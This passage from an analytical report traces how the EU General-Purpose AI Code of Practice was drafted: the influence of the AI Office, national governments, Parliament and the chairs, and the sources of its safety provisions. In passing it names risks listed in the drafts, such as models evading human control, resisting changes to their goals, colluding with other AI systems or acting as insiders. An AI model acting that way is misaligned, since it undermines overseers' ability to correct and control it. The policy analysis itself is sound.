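The guidelines did settle a different question that the chairs had left to the AI Office. In the second draft, the chairs wrote that a company modifying someone else's model should have duties only for its modification, and that they expected the office to clarify the point. According to Paul, Weiss, the guidelines include criteria for when a modification produces a new model. These criteria can determine whether the many companies that adapt existing models have any duties as providers.

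#### A subject the chairs never got

The AI Office most clearly influenced a document outside the Code, the template for the public summary of training data. The Act lists this summary among the subjects for a code of practice, but the office wrote the template itself instead of leaving it to the chairs. According to the office's page about the process, participants could comment on the template's preliminary structure until 31 January 2025.

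In the French Senate's *Political Opinion on the General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), the European affairs committee complained that stakeholders had seen only fragments of the template. It also opposed letting companies list just 10% of the websites they had used for each type of data.

Keeping the template separate benefited rightsholders because every provider has to complete it, including Meta and others that refused to sign the Code. But it also moved one of the most disputed questions about training data from the independent chairs to the Commission.

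### National governments

National governments helped create the idea of a code. In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed strict rules for the models behind products such as ChatGPT and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The final Act provided for codes of practice.

The governments were less prepared for the drafting itself and had little time to agree on detailed requests. The chairs presented the first draft to the AI Board's steering group on 27 November 2024. According to the European Commission, this was the group's first meeting, held the day before the survey on that draft closed. The chairs met the full Board on 10 December, at only its second meeting, and the second draft came out nine days later.

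The 27 national governments had better access later, in the workshops planned for January and March, where they could talk to the chairs in a smaller group than most participants could. Google, Microsoft and the US Mission all sent papers to national governments, which suggests they thought ministries could influence the result. No published record shows what those ministries asked the chairs to do.

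#### The French Senate's requests

No national government appears to have published detailed demands for the code's text. The nearest equivalent is a French Senate committee's opinion of 14 May 2025, which does not represent the French government's position. The committee regretted the third draft's "lack of ambition" and accused AI providers of blackmailing the Commission over whether they would sign the code.

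| The committee's request | What happened in the final text |
|---|---|
| More than "reasonable efforts" against models storing protected works | "Appropriate and proportionate" safeguards against infringing output |
| Due diligence on copyright instead of "reasonable efforts" | No duty to check third-party datasets |
| A different opt-out tool from robots.txt | Robots.txt kept, with an equal duty for some other tools |
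| Treating risks to fundamental rights as mandatory | Firmer process for identifying them, but no place on the mandatory list |
| Full transparency about the use of data | Most details go to authorities or downstream companies |

The final text moved closer to the committee's position on some points, but the committee probably did not cause these changes. It addressed its opinion to the Commission more than six weeks after the survey on the third draft had closed, and rightsholders and civil society groups had already made most of the same requests directly to the chairs. The opinion may have made it harder for the Commission to accept further concessions, since the committee urged it not to endorse a weak Code or yield to pressure from other countries.

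### The European Parliament

Article 56 gives Parliament no role in drawing up a code, but the chairs briefed its AI Act working group in December 2024. Parliament's internal market committee heard an update on the second draft in February 2025, according to Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 24 February 2025* (2025).

Members became more forceful after the third draft. On 25 March, the day the Act's negotiators sent their letter about rights risks, Benifei and others met AI Office staff. He told Fortune afterwards that their concerns "have been considered" and that he expected improvements. The chairs were formally responsible for the text, so the decision to meet the office suggests that the negotiators believed it could also get the text changed. Marietje Schaake, one of the chairs, also responded publicly, saying that the chairs looked forward to further discussions as they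 drafted the final version.

In July, Benifei said that the negotiators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, according to Andrews. The final text was firmer on both than the third draft. Parliament probably contributed to the change on fundamental rights, alongside civil society, given the public letter, the meeting and Benifei's report of the office's reaction. The evidence that it influenced the copyright provisions is weaker, because rightsholders had made more detailed requests. Benifei also had a political reason to claim credit, and his statement did not identify any particular provision.

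### Why the Code was ten weeks late

The Act required the Code by 2 May 2025, but the chairs finished it on 10 July. The AI Office official who spoke to Kroet said the Commission had received requests to extend the consultations. Boniface de Champris of CCIA, a technology industry association, told Haeck that the drafters had lost months to debates about matters outside the Act. Stieffatre's *European Commission postpones publication of 'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice'* describes widespread criticism and intense lobbying around the delay, though several experts involved thought that "some kind of common ground is in sight".

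The timetable was already tight before the US letter. The survey on the third draft closed on 30 March. That left less than five weeks to write the final text, while the previous round of rewriting had taken almost eight. By the end of March, the AI Office's timetable gave the date of the final version only as "from May 2025". The letter probably didn't start the delay, though it may have lengthened it.

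Missing the deadline also had few immediate consequences. The more important date was 2 August, when companies' duties began. The AI Office told participants in an email seen by Kroet to expect the text "ahead of August 2025".

The official's explanation is plausible but incomplete. If the extra weeks were meant for more consultation, most participants gained little from them, because the chairs published no fourth draft and held no further survey. The time mainly helped those who could still reach the chairs or the Commission in private.

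#### Calls to pause the Act

The delay gave opponents of the Act a new argument, that companies could hardly prepare to follow a Code they had not seen. Reuters' *Code of practice to help firms comply with AI rules may apply* (2025) reported on 3 July that Google, Meta, Mistral, the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML and several EU governments wanted to postpone the Act, partly because the Code was missing.

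The Commission refused to move the Act's legal deadlines but said the Code might apply only from the end of 2025. A week later it published the final text, and the duties for providers began on 2 August as planned, despite calls for a pause. Those calls came too late to have caused major changes to the Code, though they may have increased pressure on the Commission to produce a text large companies would accept.

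### The closed final round

Little is known about how the text changed between the last plenary on 28 March and publication. The official told Kroet that the Commission planned to find out whether companies intended to sign. Companies would have needed to read the text before committing, so the Commission would have had an ordinary reason to show it to them. But meeting them for this purpose would also have let them object to individual provisions when few others could reply.

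Five members of Parliament, including Benifei and Axel Voss, wrote a letter of complaint, which Voss posted online. They asked why the Commission had not consulted Parliament on significant late changes when "most providers reportedly received the full text", as Andrews quotes them. They also objected to the removal of material on public transparency and to weaker rules on assessing and mitigating risks.

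The letter partly supports Nemitz and Oueslati's account of companies' late access to the text, but the members of Parliament wrote of most providers rather than a few leading US companies. Their use of "reportedly" also suggests that they were relying on what others had told them, so the letter may not be independent evidence.

The members' complaint about the content has some basis. For example, the third draft required outsiders to take part in the wider risk assessment, while the final text requires them only for model evaluations. But the members did not show that providers had asked for this change after seeing the late text.

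Benifei and Michael McNamara, who both signed the letter, also welcomed the finished Code as co-chairs of Parliament's working group, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*. The two positions were consistent, since they preferred this Code to none but objected to how it had been finished.

### How the Code won approval

The Commission and the AI Board found the Code adequate on 1 August 2025, the day before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI providers began (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*). In the Commission's opinion, the Code met the requirements of Articles 53 and 55 of the Act (CADE, *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*).

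The assessment took 22 days. Officials had probably seen much of the text beforehand and settled their most serious objections while the chairs could still change it. If so, the need for approval let the Commission and governments influence the wording without formally requesting changes. But the deadline also limited their choices, because rejecting the Code in late July would have left companies with new legal duties and no agreed way to meet them.

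The Commission can go further and give the Code general validity throughout the EU. Governments would have a stronger say in that decision, because a committee of national experts could reject the Commission's proposal by a qualified majority.

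## How much came from the chairs themselves?

The first draft, which came out before participants had a text to comment on, already required providers to write a Framework, sort risks into tiers of severity, arrange outside testing and treat loss of control as a systemic risk. All four ideas reached the final text in some form. If the chairs brought these ideas with them, the AI Office may have shaped the safety rules more by choosing those thirteen people than participants did by commenting.

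The first draft is weaker evidence for this view than it looks, because nearly all of its main safety ideas were already in the AI Act, in a questionnaire the AI Office published two months before it named the chairs, or in promises companies had made to governments. The chairs' own contribution is clearer in the details and in which risks they moved up or down the list.

### How the AI Office chose them

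The AI Office did not plan on independent chairs from the start. According to CSIS, it first leaned towards drafting behind closed doors and changed course after public and political pressure. The EU's code on disinformation offered a precedent for them. Zenner and Kutterer (2024) recalled in *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation* that the first version of that code, from 2018, disappointed many auditors, and that the Commission later pushed the companies to accept an independent academic as chair.

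In August 2024, Kai Zenner and Cornelia Kutterer predicted that the chairs would have a lot of influence as "de facto pen holders". Zenner worked for Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, and Kutterer ran a consultancy. They wanted chairs who combined technical or governance expertise with experience of running international committees, and noted that many leading AI safety experts lived outside the EU.

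In its call for chairs, the European AI Office set three criteria: expertise in a working group's subject, the ability to run a large drafting process, and independence, meaning no conflicting interests. It did not require candidates to be neutral about how dangerous AI is, which would have been nearly impossible for experts on the subject.

Voss and two other members of Parliament asked the Commission how it was selecting the chairs. They had received no answer by 30 September, when the Commission announced the names, according to *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code* (Kroet, 2024). Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* adds that the three also raised questions about the leaders' international expertise.

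The chairs' influence is hard to separate from the AI Office's because the office appointed them. Several candidates' views were easy to look up, so if the office wanted rules on loss of control, it could have gotten them by appointing people who had written about it, without giving any instructions.

### What they had published

The closest match to the first draft is a paper by Markus Anderljung, later a vice-chair of the group on governance. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed four minimum standards for developers of the most capable models:

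- assess dangerous capabilities and whether people can control the model
- have outside experts examine it
- let the assessed risk decide whether and how to release it
- keep watching after release, and repeat the assessment if important new information appears

The first draft has a measure or sub-measure for each. The paper also suggested whistleblower protections. Its examples of dangerous capabilities were helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive disinformation, carrying out cyberattacks and evading human control. These are close to the four risks left on the mandatory list in the third draft and the final text, and neither list includes discrimination. The paper called for urgent action on the risks of current systems but treated that as a separate task, much as the chairs did when they took discrimination off the mandatory list.

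Not everything carried over. The paper discussed licensing AI development and avoiding large jumps in capability between models, and the first draft required neither.

The paper is also poor evidence of one person's influence. It has 24 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though being listed as an author did not mean endorsing every claim. Rishi Bommasani, later a vice-chair for transparency, gave feedback on it. A year later, *From Principles to Rules* (2024) again listed risk assessments, risk thresholds and external scrutiny as possible requirements, and cited Anderljung's paper for an overview. These requirements were standard proposals in the field by the time the chairs started work.

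Other chairs had public records that fit their roles:

- Yoshua Bengio had warned since 2023 that people could lose control of advanced AI. He chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, and Daniel Privitera led the writing of its interim edition.
- Bommasani had helped create an index that scores developers on how much they disclose.
- Anka Reuel had led a survey of unsolved technical problems in AI governance.
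- Matthias Samwald had studied how quickly AI models outgrow the benchmarks used to test them.
- Marietje Schaake had just published a book on the power of technology companies over democracies.

The chairs had differing outlooks. Their first draft included an entry on discrimination as well as material on catastrophic risks.

### The AI Office's questionnaire

The AI Office's opening consultation closed on 18 September 2024, twelve days before the office announced the chairs. *Multi-stakeholder Consultation FUTURE-PROOF AI ACT* (2024), the form completed by the digital rights group Homo Digitalis, reproduces the questions. They included long lists of risks and safety practices, and respondents marked how far they agreed with each practice.

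| In the first draft | In the AI Office's questionnaire |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Listed as a systemic risk |
| Framework | "Risk management framework" and "responsible scaling policies" |
| Tiers of severity | Risk thresholds and acceptable levels of risk |
| Forecasts | Forecasts of capabilities and risks before and during development |
| Outside testing | Independent evaluators with appropriate access to the model |
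| Whistleblower protection | Listed |
| Near-miss reporting | Listed |
| Automated AI research as a separate risk | Only "training other models", as an example of loss of control |
| Same report for managers and the AI Office | Not listed |

The chairs could have assembled most of their safety section from the lists in the office's form. The office was asking for opinions, however, so the lists do not show what it had decided.

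According to the questionnaire, the list of risks was based on recital 110 of the Act and on international approaches. The recital mentions problems in controlling models, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also lists release strategies, access to tools and the "potential to remove guardrails" as factors that affect risk. All three reappear in the first draft's list of risk sources, so anyone who started from the Act would have found them.

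The inclusion of loss of control in the draft is only weak evidence that the chairs' own views were responsible. Suppose a panel with these chairs' backgrounds had a 95% chance of listing it, and a different panel, working from the same law and questionnaire, had an 80% chance. Finding it in the draft would then multiply the odds that the chairs' views were responsible by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would give a similar answer.

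The draft's departures from the questionnaire are more revealing. The office had listed major accidents and harm to privacy among the systemic risks, but the European Commission's first draft moved both into the passage on further risks that companies "may identify". The draft also gave automated AI research its own entry, and its list of dangerous tendencies included resistance to having goals changed and "colluding" with other AI systems. These terms come from AI safety research and go well beyond the recital's wording on alignment.

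These choices probably came from the chairs. They shift the text's focus towards the dangers of very capable models and, in the case of privacy, away from rights. This is uncertain mainly because the AI Office was also due to give group 2 a separate proposal for the list, which may have differed from the questionnaire.

### What companies had already promised

In its call, the European AI Office told participants that the Code should take account of the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In that voluntary code, from October 2023, the G7 already asked for internal and independent external testing. Much of recital 110 of the AI Act follows the G7 code's list of risks, and CSIS described the Act itself as inspired by that code. So the Act and the G7 code are not independent sources for the same idea.

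In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The Code's first draft called for a tier at which risk would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards". The wording is so close that the chairs, or someone advising them, almost certainly took it from the Seoul commitments.

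Some details in the first draft match individual companies' policies. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and the draft used the same interval as its example. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had a category for machine learning research, so even the draft's entry on automated AI research had a precedent.

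These matches weaken the claim that the chairs invented the safety content, but they don't show that companies lobbied for it. A company can promise something voluntarily without wanting a regulator to check it. Meta, for example, signed the commitments in Seoul but later refused to sign the Code. The people who wrote the companies' policies also often came from the same small research community as the chairs, so an idea could pass through a paper, a company policy and a summit before it reached the draft.

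### What the 427 submissions could have added

The chairs wrote in the European Commission's first draft that they had begun work in October, which gave them about six weeks to review the 427 submissions to the opening consultation and write 36 pages. With so little time, the easiest ideas to adopt were those that appeared in the law, the questionnaire and many of the submissions.

Most of the submissions are hard to examine. In January 2025, the Berlin researcher Robert Gorwa asked the Commission for all of them. According to *Consultation on 'Trustworthy General-Purpose AI'*, he later narrowed the request to 22 documents from model providers. The Commission missed its deadlines before sending several batches of attachments, and the public record of the request does not show what they contained.

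The few published answers give mixed evidence. Homo Digitalis asked for a clear definition of unacceptable risk, independent assessors and public risk assessments. The first draft moved towards all three, but the questionnaire had already suggested similar measures. The group also wanted the list of risks to place fundamental rights higher and cover the full range of them. The chairs did less than it asked, and placed privacy lower than the questionnaire had.

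The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL, 2024), an industry-backed think tank, asked for a code that was "not prescriptive". The first draft gave companies a lot of discretion, but it was also unfinished, so its vagueness is not evidence that the chairs agreed with CIPL.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) takes a different view, describing the Code as shaped "to a significant extent by industry participation". It cites the article by Nemitz and Oueslati and a report on Meta's refusal to sign, but these deal mainly with later events and contain little about where the first draft came from. The paper's more useful point is that general-purpose AI entered the Act late in the negotiations, so lawmakers left the rules on it relatively underspecified. This gave whoever drafted the Code more discretion, whether the ideas came from the chairs or from companies.

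### How the drafting principles changed

The first draft set out six principles for writing the Code. The sixth, "Support and growth of the AI safety ecosystem", encouraged developers, academics, civil society and governments to share tools and evidence. In the European Commission's second draft, five weeks later, the heading referred to an ecosystem for "safe, human centric and trustworthy AI". The chairs made the same change twice more in the paragraph and added a reference to recital 1 of the Act, which mentions human-centric and trustworthy AI.

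If the first heading reflected the vocabulary of the chairs' own field, someone persuaded them to use the EU's instead. One candidate is ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI. Its *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024), on the first draft, opened with a section on trustworthiness in the title and principles, and pointed out that the original consultation had used the word in its title. ALLAI's *Trustworthiness of GPAI* (2024), submitted to that consultation, had already devoted a chapter to the concept.

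ALLAI may have prompted the change, but the AI Office, which gave the chairs legal advice, could have suggested the same correction, and the first draft's preamble already contained the EU phrase. The change had little visible effect on the duties. The paragraph still promoted sharing "AI safety infrastructure", and three months later the chairs removed discrimination from the mandatory list.

The second draft's new seventh principle had more practical content. Under it, the Code should encourage companies to compete in improving safety methods, and should recognise a less burdensome method if a company could show that it achieved "equal or superior safety outcomes". Comments on the first draft are a likelier cause of this addition than CIPL's September request for flexibility, which the chairs already had when they wrote the first draft without such a principle. The principle benefits companies,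 but researchers who knew how immature the testing methods were could also have wanted it.

The chairs changed their list of influences as well:

| First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Research on AI governance | Kept | Kept |
| International approaches | Kept | Kept |
| EU codes such as the one on disinformation | Kept | Dropped |
| Expertise of working group members | Kept | Kept |
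| | Industry best practice | Kept |
| | Expertise of providers | Kept |

This shows that the chairs were drawing on companies' practices and experience by December. They may have been doing so in November too, since the first draft already contained the fourfold interval and the word "intolerable". The chairs had also become more willing to credit companies in public, perhaps because they now needed the companies to sign.

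### What the chairs have said since

The chairs have said little in public about pressure, and their confidentiality declarations limit what they can reveal until July 2030. During the drafting, they described feedback in general, positive terms. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) calls the feedback "extremely helpful, resulting in substantial changes", the same words as the second draft. Repeated wording like this is weak evidence of how much the comments mattered.

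The chairs were more specific about why the third draft was late. According to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, they wanted the text to reflect the feedback they had received and to be legally robust. When the draft appeared, the European Commission reported that the chairs stressed the need to balance clear commitments with flexibility. Both statements describe a compromise, but neither includes details of what anyone gave up.

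The chairs also became more explicit about their independence. The first draft said the AI Office had selected them for expertise, experience and independence. The second added "including absence of financial interests". Somebody may have questioned their independence between the drafts, or the chairs may have wanted to be clearer.

Two vice-chairs, Alexander Zacherl and Marta Ziosi, have since supported an international call for AI "red lines", which are limits that no developer may cross (*Individual Signatories*). The Code sets no such common limits, which suggests that the final text is less strict than at least these two vice-chairs might have liked. But they may think that red lines belong in a treaty between governments rather than in a voluntary code.

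### Would other chairs have written a different Code?

How much came from the chairs themselves depends on who would otherwise have held the role. The AI Office could choose only from academics and independent experts who had volunteered by 25 August 2024, so a panel of company employees was never likely. The office could have appointed a panel made up mainly of fundamental rights lawyers, or one of engineers with experience of product standards. If it had kept to its original plan, there might have been no independent chairs.

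Any of these groups would have worked from the same law and probably the same questionnaire. The table gives rough judgments about what they would have written.

| Provision | Under other chairs | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control among the listed risks | Probably the same | High |
| A written Framework with risk thresholds | Probably the same | Fairly high |
| Some outside testing before release | Probably the same | Fairly high |
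| Automated AI research as a separate risk | Probably absent | Moderate |
| Same report for managers and the AI Office | Probably absent | Moderate |
| Protection against models acting as insiders | Probably absent | Low |
| Outside testing extended to every identified risk | Probably absent | Low |
| Discrimination off the mandatory list | Depends on the panel | Low |

If rights lawyers had been the chairs, they would probably have kept privacy as high on the list as it was in the questionnaire, and would have been slower to drop discrimination. But the Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, so they might have ended up with a narrower entry. Standards engineers might have written more about documents and procedures and less about models that resist control. An AI Office working mainly with providers would probably have stayed close to the Seoul promises,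 with weaker outside testing.

The two rows on later provisions are uncertain for a different reason. Both provisions first appeared in the third draft, after two rounds of comments. They look like the work of people with strong views on safety, but stakeholders may have asked for them in confidential submissions.

The same thirteen people were responsible for all four texts, so their backgrounds alone cannot explain why they changed their minds between drafts, as they did on discrimination. Their backgrounds can still help explain where the Code started and which arguments they found convincing.
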